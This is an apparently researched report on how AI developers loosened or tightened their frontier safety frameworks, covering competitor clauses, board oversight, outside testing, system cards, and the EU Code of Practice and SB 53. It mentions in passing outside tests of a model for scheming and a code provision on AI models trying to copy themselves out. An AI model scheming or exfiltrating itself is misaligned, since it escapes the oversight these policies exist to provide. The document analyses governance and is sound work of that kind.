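Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause even if competitors did not. Version 3.0 of its framework separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what others do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will argue for the recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The policy attributes this change to a *collective action problem*, a situation in which everyone would be better off if all held back but nobody gains much by holding back alone. It says that the risk that matters to society is the combined risk from all AI developers, and that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe. It also says that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

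#### The commitments that remain

Version 3.0 still includes promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do and apply only to "highly capable" models. For now, that means models that reach the policy's threshold of compressing two years of AI progress into one.

| Situation when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
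| Strong evidence that every competitor that has one, or soon will, can strongly argue that it has contained the risk | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay as needed |
| One such competitor has strong safeguards and another has weak ones | No promise to delay |
| Anthropic can't tell how close its competitors are | No promise to delay |

Anthropic also promises a "significant effort" to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better than its own and no harder or costlier to adopt, but it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

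Version 3.0 in effect changes the default from pausing to continuing. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to pause if its security wasn't ready, unless it concluded that a rival was being reckless and formally lowered its requirements. Under version 3.0, it may continue unless it has clear evidence of a lead or strong evidence that all its competitors are careful. The difference matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its competitors are doing, which it says will often be the case.

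A model that could help an expert team create a new pathogen, but couldn't speed up AI research enough to count as "highly capable," would not trigger either promise to delay. For that danger, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 ones, applied to more kinds of use. It recommends stricter protections for the industry, which would probably mean security at roughly RAND's level 4. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had expected to need the ASL-4 standards itself at a comparable threshold.

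#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gives three practical reasons in its post announcing the revision. First, its tests are often inconclusive. Its models pass most of the quick tests related to biological weapons, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high either. Even a long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Second, governments have moved slowly and now prioritize competitiveness and growth. Third, a single company may be unable to build the safeguards needed for the most capable models. Anthropic cites RAND's judgment that its highest security level is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community.

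Anthropic says it could have defined its higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It chose instead to say openly that it could no longer make the old promise. This is more candid than keeping the promise while quietly weakening what it required, and it is better for a company to reconsider a promise before it has a finished model ready to release.

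The reasons support a narrower change better than the one Anthropic made. If nobody can yet build adequate safeguards for a very dangerous model, a pause would be long and expensive, but the original promise would also have protected people most in that case. Anthropic didn't need to rewrite the policy to respond to reckless rivals, because the footnote in version 2.2 already let it do so. The old policy didn't, however, let Anthropic continue when its own safeguards were inadequate and it couldn't show that a rival's were worse.

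A supporter of the change could say that such uncertainty is permanent, so the old rule would have forced Anthropic to stop at some point while less careful companies carried on. Whether stopping would make the world safer depends on how much Anthropic's presence at the frontier improves other companies' behaviour. As evidence that it does, Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its own. But if Anthropic's example led other companies to make promises, it could also lead them to drop those promises.

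#### What became stricter

Version 3.0 is firmer than version 2.2 about known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make these weapons, and it lists this among the plans that don't depend on competitors. The footnote in version 2.2 would have let it lower those protections.

Anthropic also set rules for using the marginal-risk argument. They apply when it judges that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with others. Its Risk Report, a regular public account of the dangers of its models, must then explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how much the comparison counted in the decision. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has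 done to warn the public and seek regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board must approve the report, and so must the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to its policy. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve it on their own.

These rules for making the argument are better than those in Anthropic's old footnote or Google DeepMind's framework. Unlike OpenAI's clause, they don't require the company to stay more protective than the rival it cites. Anthropic still includes its appendix of commitments related to competitors in version 3.4 of its framework, effective 8 July 2026.

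### Whether any company has used a clause

Anthropic doesn't appear to have used its footnote before version 3.0 replaced it. In May 2025, when Claude Opus 4 might have reached the lower weapons threshold, the company applied ASL-3 safeguards instead of lowering its requirements. In February 2026, it still described a race that would penalise a careful developer as something in the future.

OpenAI's clause requires the company to publicly acknowledge any adjustment. OpenAI had an obvious occasion to use the clause when it released Astra, its first Critical model, but it based the release decision on Astra's own safeguards instead.

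The less formal comparisons are harder to trace. Google DeepMind can count rivals' weak safeguards in a safety case without announcing it, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can do much the same when it considers baseline risk. Either company could have relied on a competitor's conduct to approve a model without outsiders knowing. Anthropic acted more visibly on the same reasoning by rewriting its policy so that it no longer needed an exception.

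## Who decides, who checks from outside, and what is published

Many of the promises described so far depend on judgments, such as whether a model has crossed a threshold or whether its safeguards are good enough. Companies therefore set out in their frameworks who makes these judgments, which outsiders may check them and what is published. In the revisions before August 2025, Anthropic gave its staff stronger ways to hold the company to its policy and added some outside review. OpenAI gave its staff a way to report violations and promised to publish more, but it promised less information to its board and less access to outside testers than before. xAI dropped a promise of outside testing just after the period ended.

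### OpenAI's advisers, leadership and board

Both versions of OpenAI's framework set the same order of decisions. Staff test a model, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses) decides. The board can reverse the decision. The advisory group can't block a release by withholding its advice, because both versions let leadership act without it.

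OpenAI changed most of the arrangements around these steps.

| Subject | Beta | Version 2 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers for the board | Monthly reports, and documents without having to ask | "Visibility into processes", and reports on demand | Looser |
| Appointing the advisory group | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership | Looser |
| What staff can see | Reports and decisions, with redactions | A summary on request | Looser |
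| Emergency drills | At least yearly, as a recommendation | No provision | Looser |
| Reports of violations | No provision | Any employee can report, and OpenAI investigates | Tighter |
| Review of the framework | When a team makes a case for a change | At least once a year | Tighter |

The most important change is to the papers the board receives. When OpenAI published the Beta, thezvi welcomed the board's power to reverse decisions because it gave directors an option other than firing the chief executive, as they had done a month earlier. It was still unclear how OpenAI would keep the directors informed and whether they would feel able to use the power.

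The Beta partly answered the first question. It required the advisory group's chair to share a case with the board when sending it to leadership, so the directors would already have seen it if the chief executive went ahead with a release the group opposed. Under version 2, OpenAI promises only to send the group's recommendations to leadership. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, but its members must first know about an issue to ask about it.

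The committee may partly make up for this loss. The board formed it in May 2024, after the Beta, and OpenAI's update for the Paris summit (2025) describes its role in overseeing major releases. A small committee with one subject can follow that subject more closely than a full board can. The governance item in OpenAI's change log for version 2 mentions only the advisory group and leadership, so readers would not have learned from it that the board no longer received regular papers.

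### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a model is far enough below a threshold and whether its safeguards meet the standard. Before releasing a model, they must share their decision, the evidence and any feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Neither body has to approve the release, but both learn of it in time to object.

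Anthropic expanded the officer's duties in version 2.0 of its framework. The officer approves decisions on training and release, checks major contracts against the policy and promptly tells the board about any breach that poses a material risk. If the policy is unintentionally ambiguous, the company follows the officer's or the chief executive's interpretation and aims to clarify the text later. The officer also helps to write the policy and receives complaints that the company has broken it, so one employee holds all these roles.

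Anthropic limits this conflict of interest in several ways. Staff can report possible breaches anonymously, the company promises to protect them from retaliation, and complaints about the officer can go to one or more directors. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of a company, to discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. It must investigate reports of breaches and periodically publish information about them. Anthropic has since added reporting channels, including a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

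These channels work better against breaches of the policy than against changes to it. In April 2025, an engineer who found weak controls on colleagues with access to the model weights could have reported a possible breach. After version 2.2 of the policy narrowed the commitment on insiders that May, the same weakness might no longer have been a breach. She could still have raised it through a separate channel for concerns about the policy or the risk of Anthropic's models, but Anthropic would have had no breach to correct.

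OpenAI's provision for raising concerns in version 2 is less detailed. It refers staff to the company's general policy, and OpenAI promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if a report proves true. OpenAI doesn't promise anonymity or protection from retaliation in the framework, though a general policy can cover both.

Google DeepMind later became less specific about who decides. Version 2.0 of its framework named the internal councils responsible, but version 3.0, from September 2025, replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". When the councils were named, a regulator or journalist could ask about their members, meetings and decisions. The same councils may still do the work, but under the new wording Google DeepMind could give it to a different committee, or perhaps a single manager, without changing its framework.

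### Testing and review by outsiders

The Beta listed the emergency drills and two kinds of outside checks under the heading "Accountability". Independent third parties would audit OpenAI's test results by reproducing them or reviewing the methods. OpenAI also promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models, so that outsiders could test them more deeply.

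These promises were firm but not very precise. OpenAI didn't say which researchers or governments would get access, or how long before a release. The advisory group would decide how often audits took place.

In version 2, OpenAI made outside testing depend on its own judgment. It will work with third parties to evaluate a model if it decides that a release "warrants deeper testing" and only "when available and feasible". It sets similar conditions for outside tests of its safeguards, which it may seek in particular for models above the High threshold. The advisory group "may opt" to get independent expert opinions. Version 2 drops the promises of audited test results and government access to models, but OpenAI still requires outside audits of its security for High models.

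The condition about availability is reasonable, because few organisations can run these tests and a company can't promise to use testers who don't exist. But that condition already covers the shortage of testers, so the shortage doesn't explain why outside testing also depends on OpenAI deciding it is warranted.

That second condition can keep outsiders away when they would help most, which is when a company's own tests understate a model's risk. Suppose OpenAI's automated tests put a new model just below High because the testers prompted it badly. The advisory group may then conclude that no further action is needed, and no outsider would have to examine the model before its release. Under the Beta, an auditor reviewing the methods might have found the mistake.

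OpenAI's change log mentions the drills, but neither the log nor the post announcing version 2 mentions the audits or outside access. Dropping the promise of outside access is therefore a silent change by Zhu's definition, as were at least 30% of all the changes in the study.

OpenAI did more outside testing than version 2 of its framework requires. In answers that appear in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a reporting scheme run by an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, the company says it gave outside testers access to versions of GPT-4o for several months before release and worked with the American and British AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that test models. For o1, METR tested autonomy and AI research skills, and Apollo, another independent evaluator, tested for scheming, meaning covert pursuit of the model's own goals. OpenAI published findings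 from both where it considered them relevant. It could stop all of this without breaking version 2.

#### Anthropic's promises to outsiders

Anthropic moved the other way in version 2.0, though modestly. Its promises differ in strength:

- It will seek input from outside experts while it develops and runs its assessments, and it "may" do so before making final decisions.
- It will notify a US government body if a model needs stronger protection than ASL-2.
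- It will commission an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed the policy's main procedures.
- It plans to share its confidential list of worrying weapons abilities with organisations such as the AI Safety Institutes.

None of these gives a government the right to test a model. Officials who learn that a model needs ASL-3 protection still depend on Anthropic for the evidence. The annual review is also narrower than the audits in OpenAI's Beta. A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic wrote a report on a model and sent it to the board on time, but would not judge whether the report was right. Anthropic stated this limit and noted that nobody had yet done such a review for a policy of this kind.

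In 2026, Anthropic introduced external review of the substance of its Risk Reports. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request these reviews and approve the reviewers. From version 3.4, different reviewers can examine different sections, as long as each part has at least one reviewer who sees it without redactions. These reviews are a stronger outside check than anything in Anthropic's framework when the EU duties began.

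#### xAI's revision

xAI's February 2025 draft included a commitment to testing by external red teams, outsiders who attack a model to find its weaknesses. The company replaced that commitment in its August 2025 text and published no account of the revision, so readers could discover the change only by comparing the two documents. Zhu's rates of silence therefore leave the revision out.

The change removed a check that outsiders had reason to want. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without the usual safety report. Fortune (2025) asked whether one existed or would be published, and the company didn't reply. The public therefore couldn't tell at the time whether xAI had kept the commitment to outside testing still in its draft.

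### From scorecards to reports

In version 2.0, Anthropic introduced two reports to support its decisions. A *Capability Report* gives the test results and argues that a model is far enough below a threshold. A *Safeguards Report* describes the protections for a more capable model and argues that they meet the required standard. Both also make a recommendation about release. Internal teams comment on the reports, and staff can read summaries. Anthropic promises to publish summaries, without sensitive details, when it releases a model.

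OpenAI adopted the same pair of reports in version 2 of its framework and acknowledged the parallel with Anthropic. In its announcement, OpenAI described its Capabilities Reports as "formerly known as" the Preparedness Scorecard, but the scorecard rated each danger before and after safeguards, while the Capabilities Reports cover what the model can do. A separate report covers how well the safeguards work. Instead of the after-safeguards rating, decision-makers get a written argument that includes an assessment of the remaining risk and any notable gaps in the evidence.

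OpenAI also makes a firmer promise to the public in version 2. It had published its ratings under the Beta, but had not promised to publish the scorecard. Version 2 commits it to releasing the scope of its tests, the evaluations for each tracked danger and its reasons for going ahead with a "major" deployment. For a model above High, it must also describe the safeguards. OpenAI may redact or summarise any of this, and the text sets no deadline.

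Deadlines matter because companies were already publishing reports late. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI published the system card for Deep Research, its research agent, weeks after releasing the product. On 2 April 2025, Google told the magazine that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but a week later it still hadn't published one. A report published after release can't inform customers' first decisions about using the model, or give outsiders time to challenge the company's reasoning before release.

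### GPT-4.1 and the duty to publish

OpenAI's promise to publish leaves much to the company's discretion, as GPT-4.1 shows. OpenAI launched the model on 14 April 2025, one day before the date on version 2 of its framework, and published no system card for it. At first, only developers could use it, through OpenAI's API. Willison (2025) reports that it scored higher than GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on coding benchmarks.

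The Beta was still in force on the day of the launch, and it didn't clearly require a system card. It did mention system cards as an example of OpenAI's existing safety processes. Under Zhu's rules, that mention counts as a standing promise, but OpenAI had not said that every model would get a card.

Whether version 2 called for a system card for GPT-4.1 depends on which of OpenAI's texts one reads. In the framework, OpenAI promises information about "major deployments". In the announcement, it promises findings "with each frontier model release, just as we've done" for six earlier releases. Those six include GPT-4.5, which GPT-4.1 beat at coding, and the smaller o3-mini, so a reader of the announcement could reasonably have expected a card for GPT-4.1.

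OpenAI gave its explanation in May, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. McKay, in *OpenAI Brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT*, quotes Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, saying the model performed "at parity with GPT-4o" on standard safety evaluations. He also said that it added no new modalities (kinds of input or output) or ways of interacting with the model, and that it didn't surpass o3 in intelligence.

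The comparison with o3 is the best part of this argument. If a stronger model is below High, a weaker one probably is too, and version 2 covers only deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't address. But a model that is weaker overall could still be unusually good at coding, and so might also be unusually good at finding software flaws. OpenAI tracks cyberattacks separately for that reason. Equal scores on standard safety tests don't settle the question either, because a model can refuse harmful requests as reliably as its predecessor and still be more capable when someone gets past the refusals.

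OpenAI doesn't appear to have broken its framework, because the company itself decides which deployments are major. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the advisory group decides, and OpenAI doesn't promise to publish the decision. The same would be true for a model whose omission was harder to defend.

In May, OpenAI also opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page with results for several models, including GPT-4.1. According to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*, the company called these "a subset" of its safety results and promised periodic updates. For GPT-4.1, the hub gave the public some of what a system card would have contained, a month after the model's launch.

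OpenAI later began reporting smaller changes more simply, in short additions to existing system cards. Its *Deployment safety* page lists these additions, including one for an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna. A similar addition to GPT-4o's card, with GPT-4.1's results for each tracked danger, would have let outsiders check Heidecke's argument when GPT-4.1 came out.

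## What the EU code requires on the points that had changed

A company that signs the EU code must carry out its own framework, and that framework must meet the code's minimum requirements. If a company dropped a promise before August 2025 and the code sets a minimum on the same subject, the company must bring back some version of the promise. If the code sets no minimum on that subject, the looser text stands, and the European Union's AI Office can hold the company only to that text.

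The table compares the main company changes with the final text of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). "Restores" means a signatory must make the old kind of promise again, and "accepts" means the looser text can satisfy the code.

| Company change | What the code requires | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI removed persuasion | Thresholds for "harmful manipulation" | Restores |
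| Anthropic's revised framework had no cyber threshold | Thresholds for "cyber offence" | Restores |
| OpenAI dropped its Medium level, and Google DeepMind later dropped "2x" | Thresholds that "are measurable", at levels the company chooses | Mostly accepts |
| Anthropic and OpenAI put off defining safeguards for their highest thresholds | A "high-level description" of the safeguards for each threshold | Partly restores |
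| OpenAI and Google DeepMind dropped fixed testing intervals | "Trigger points" for tests, which the company chooses and justifies | Partly restores |
| Anthropic excluded insiders with access to model weights | Protection against "insider threats" | Restores |
| Google DeepMind's response plan "may" include a hold | Signatories "will only proceed" if they find the risk acceptable | Partly restores |
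| OpenAI exempted most models made from less capable ones | Lighter duties for "similarly safe or safer" models | Accepts, with conditions |
| Three companies added competitor clauses | No equivalent clause | Ignores |
| OpenAI and xAI dropped promises of outside testing | Independent external evaluators, with two exceptions | Restores |

### Dangers and thresholds

Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code defines manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. For each risk, a company must set thresholds based on what a model can do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has no threshold for manipulation, so as a signatory the company needs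 one, though it can choose where to set it.

The code can also cover a risk whose harm is slow and reversible, because it treats speed and irreversibility as "contributing characteristics". One of OpenAI's five tests, by contrast, requires harm to be instantaneous or irremediable.

The code also requires part of the search for unknown dangers that OpenAI had dropped. Signatories must follow a structured process to look for other risks, including risks to democratic processes and risks from concentration of power, and must run open-ended tests for unexpected model behaviour. The code doesn't require the dedicated team or the monthly report that OpenAI had promised.

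The rules on thresholds leave more to the company. At least one threshold for each risk must lie above the model's current abilities. OpenAI has no level above Critical, so after it rated Astra Critical for cyberattacks in September 2026, the code, read literally, would require it to define a higher level for any version it offers in the EU. But a company with only two levels can satisfy the rule for most models, so the code doesn't require OpenAI to restore its Medium level. A threshold such as Google DeepMind's acceleration from "historical rates" is harder to defend as measurable, though the code doesn't require a number.

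The duty to describe safeguards in advance is relevant to Anthropic's delay in defining ASL-4. A company that names a threshold must at least outline the safeguards it would need there, which is less than the full standard Anthropic promised in 2023. It must also estimate when it expects a model to pass the highest threshold its models have already reached.

### Testing

Signatories must run quick tests at points they choose, based for example on time, training compute or stage of development. A company that promises only to test "regularly" would have to name those points and justify them. But it could choose a few widely spaced points, and the public might never see them, because the code requires companies to publish only a summary of the framework, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

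A company must complete a full assessment before releasing a model. If the model is among its most capable on the market, the company must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a better one will replace it within a month, or it counts as similarly safe. This roughly matches the interval in Anthropic's later framework. The code's six-month requirement applies only after release, whereas OpenAI's old rule of testing at every doubling of effective compute also covered models in training.

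The code requires better tests. Testers must try to draw out as much of a model's ability as the relevant attackers could, and the code lists fine-tuning as one technique for doing so. It also treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. Anthropic had complained that a three-month schedule produced rushed tests, and the code addresses this by protecting the time for each test.

### Unacceptable risk and security

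If a company finds a model's risk unacceptable, or foresees that it soon will, it must reduce the risk before continuing to develop, release or use the model. It can restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and then assess the risk again. The rule covers internal use, which most company frameworks covered in little detail.

Google DeepMind's framework lets it keep training a model whose security isn't ready, as long as it writes a response plan. Under the code, it could continue only after finding the risk acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in its tests and failures of its safeguards. But the company itself sets and applies the criteria for "acceptable". It must give the AI Office a detailed justification only by the time it releases the model, so it could train for months without any outsider having checked its judgment.

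The security requirements are more specific. Signatories must name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. The code's definition of insiders covers people with access to sensitive resources, such as senior managers and researchers, and AI models that try to copy themselves out. It therefore includes the employees whom Anthropic had excluded in version 2.2. Required measures include background checks and regular reviews of who has access, or alternatives that achieve the same aims.

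The list of attackers must also include a team of about ten professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no prior access. This team is close to the organised criminals at level 3 of RAND's scale, whereas Google DeepMind had recommended level 2 for models that help people make weapons.

### Comparisons with other models

A company can reduce its duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must create no materially different route to harm, score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, and have no known feature that would materially increase the risk. The company makes this comparison separately for each risk. If the model passes, the company can skip outside evaluation and need not publish a summary of its report.

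Under the code, OpenAI would have needed benchmark scores for GPT-4.1 on each risk, including cyberattacks, rather than just its general claim that the model didn't surpass o3 in intelligence.

A model can serve as a reference if the company has put it through the code's full assessment, or if it was already on the market when the Commission published the code. The earlier revisions can therefore still have an effect, because a model released in spring 2025 under a loosened framework can become the standard of comparison for later ones. The exception is when there are other reasonable grounds to think the earlier model's risk unacceptable.

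The code contains no competitor clause. A company needs enough information about any model it uses as a reference to assess that model fully. If the model belongs to someone else, this includes its weights, which rules out most rivals' closed models. The nearest allowance exempts a model from the security rules if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. This is narrower than Google DeepMind's later provision, which also covers models with similar abilities.

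The code does not forbid a company from counting a rival's conduct in its own criteria for acceptable risk, but the company would have to convince the AI Office that those criteria keep the risk from its model acceptable. The code refers to risks "stemming from the model", which gives the office some basis for rejecting a pure marginal-risk argument, though a company could dispute that reading.

### External evaluators

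A company must have outside evaluators test its model unless the model is similarly safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The code therefore has no equivalent of OpenAI's condition that a release must "warrant" deeper testing, but it includes a stricter version of OpenAI's condition that outside testing be available. If a company finds no evaluators, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

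Under the exception for similarly safe models, a company that tests a model badly could get scores low enough to skip outside evaluation. To prevent this, the code requires strong testing methods and a wide margin for measurement errors, but the company itself applies both.

After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe. Signatories may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. None of the frameworks described so far included such protections for outsiders.

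### Revising a framework under the code

A signatory must review its framework at least every 12 months, counted from the release of its model, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate or is not being followed. The review must cover any breaches since the previous review and the reasons for them. When the signatory updates the framework, it must add a version number, a date and a changelog describing "how and why" the text has changed. It must give the AI Office the full text within five business days of final approval.

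These rules would have prevented Meta from replacing its framework without changing the version number, if Meta had signed the code. They do less to prevent companies from leaving changes out of the changelog, because a general explanation might satisfy the "how and why" requirement. Zhu argues that the law should require a list of every change. If a changelog is vague, the AI Office can compare the two full texts, but readers who see only summaries cannot.

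Signatories may also loosen their frameworks, as long as the result remains "state of the art". The code defines this as going beyond best practice, which it defines as the methods that providers of such models accept as the best at the time. The standard could therefore fall if all the leading companies relaxed their methods together.

### Signatories and enforcement

Twelve companies had frameworks in March 2025, though xAI's was a draft. Six of them signed the whole code: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere. xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Because xAI dropped its promise of outside red teams in August 2025, its signature matters more than its framework on that point. Mistral AI, for which METR had found no framework, also signed.

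Meta refused to sign the code. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reported the company's objections that the code would hold back innovation and that Europe had taken "the wrong path". The AI Act still applies to Meta. The European Commission suggests that companies that don't sign do a "gap analysis" comparing their measures with those in the code. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

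The EU's publicly known steps under the code have so far been mostly preparatory, apart from the AI Office's compliance dialogues with companies. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance. According to the Commission, signatories also formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the code consistently. The AI Office plans to review the code at least every two years, and companies will have to decide whether to sign each new version.

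### Separate compliance documents and California's law

Some companies now keep a document for regulators alongside their public safety policy. Anthropic has had a Frontier Compliance Framework since December 2025, and OpenAI followed with a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. In its framework, Anthropic promises to publish a changelog with justifications within thirty days of a material update. Zhu traces this promise to the wording of California's law.

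Such a document can bind a company more tightly in law while requiring less than its public policy does. Suppose the public policy promises testing every six months, but the compliance document promises it only "at appropriate points". If regulators treat the compliance document as the company's framework, skipping a six-month test breaks only a voluntary promise, and the company could loosen its public policy without affecting its legal duties. Whether the separate documents add protection therefore depends on whether the text the company has given the regulator includes the stricter promises.

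California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework, which must also cover the use of models inside the company. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new text and a justification within thirty days. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The public sees more under SB 53 than under the EU code, because developers must publish the framework, not just send it to an official. But SB 53 doesn't define a "material modification", so a company has some room to decide that a small loosening needs no justification.

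### Did companies loosen their frameworks because of the code?

Under the code, a company answers to a regulator for carrying out its own framework, so breaking a precise promise has more serious consequences. Companies might have removed such promises before the code took effect for this reason. The drafts of the code show what each company could have known when it revised its framework.

| Company revision | Latest EU text at the time |
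|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, 15 October 2024 | None, though the AI Act was in force and a consultation had closed in September |
| Google DeepMind 2.0, 4 February 2025 | Second draft, 19 December 2024 |
| Anthropic 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Third draft, March 2025 |
| OpenAI 2, 15 April 2025 | Third draft |
| Anthropic 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Third draft |

Anthropic made its largest revision a month before the first draft of the code, which CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* dates to 14 November 2024. Anthropic could have expected stricter law in general, but it couldn't have tailored its changes to the draft.

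OpenAI had much more information about the coming code. The first draft already named large-scale persuasion and manipulation as a systemic risk, according to Akin Gump's *EU AI Act in Action*. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) included a commitment on external risk assessment. OpenAI still dropped persuasion and its promise of outside audits from its framework in April 2025. If it wanted to escape legal duties, these were poor choices, because signing the code would bring similar duties back. Dropping its fixed testing rule and its Medium limit makes more sense as preparation for the code, which leaves both matters largely to the company. A company that planned a separate document for regulators could also have loosened its public framework on any subject.

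The drafts of the code were also becoming more flexible. The second draft suggested linking particular abilities to particular safeguards and tracking them with performance indicators. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed the indicators and said not to expect them in the final version. The drafters had consulted the companies in workshops and drawn on industry practice, so the companies may have influenced the code as well as been influenced by it.

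Changes after August 2025 are also evidence against the idea that companies loosened their commitments simply to beat the deadline. Outside the three revisions that Zhu traced before the EU duties began, 152 of 216 changes to existing commitments (70%) still loosened them, compared with 87% before. The drop could reflect some rush before August 2025, but the 87% comes mainly from two major rewrites of the oldest frameworks. Companies may also have seen the start of enforcement in August 2026 as the real deadline.

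The direct evidence for competition as an explanation is stronger, because companies' frameworks include clauses that refer openly to what rivals do. Anthropic later also gave competition as its reason for ending its unilateral promise to pause. Competition explains the changes to rules on safeguards and pauses better than it explains the removal of details that were easy to keep, such as OpenAI's emergency drills.

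Companies may also have revised their frameworks because their models were approaching thresholds. When tests can no longer rule out a danger, as Bengio and colleagues report for three companies, a company has a reason to add safeguards but also a motive to narrow a standard it will soon have to meet. Anthropic's change on insiders fits this explanation well, because it came eight days before the company first applied ASL-3. OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework fits poorly, because OpenAI had rated its models only Medium.

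Companies' experience with their first frameworks explains some changes that the other explanations leave out. Anthropic described problems with its three-month testing schedule before it lengthened the interval, and OpenAI said it hadn't used its lower risk levels in practice. These explanations are compatible, because a company can honestly find a rule burdensome and also be glad to drop it before a regulator can enforce it.

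| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Anticipation of the code | Internal legal advice to remove enforceable promises, or more loosening by companies that expected to sign than by others |
| Competition | Edits that follow rivals' releases or weaker frameworks, and internal estimates of the cost of delay |
| Models approaching thresholds | Test results or security gaps that the company knew about just before it changed the relevant rule |
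| Experience | Records of rules that failed in practice, and replacements that produced better tests or safeguards |

Some of this evidence may already exist outside the companies. The drafters received 354 responses to their survey on the first draft and 336 on the second. If the responses identify the companies that sent them, researchers could compare what each company asked the drafters to leave out with what it removed from its own framework.
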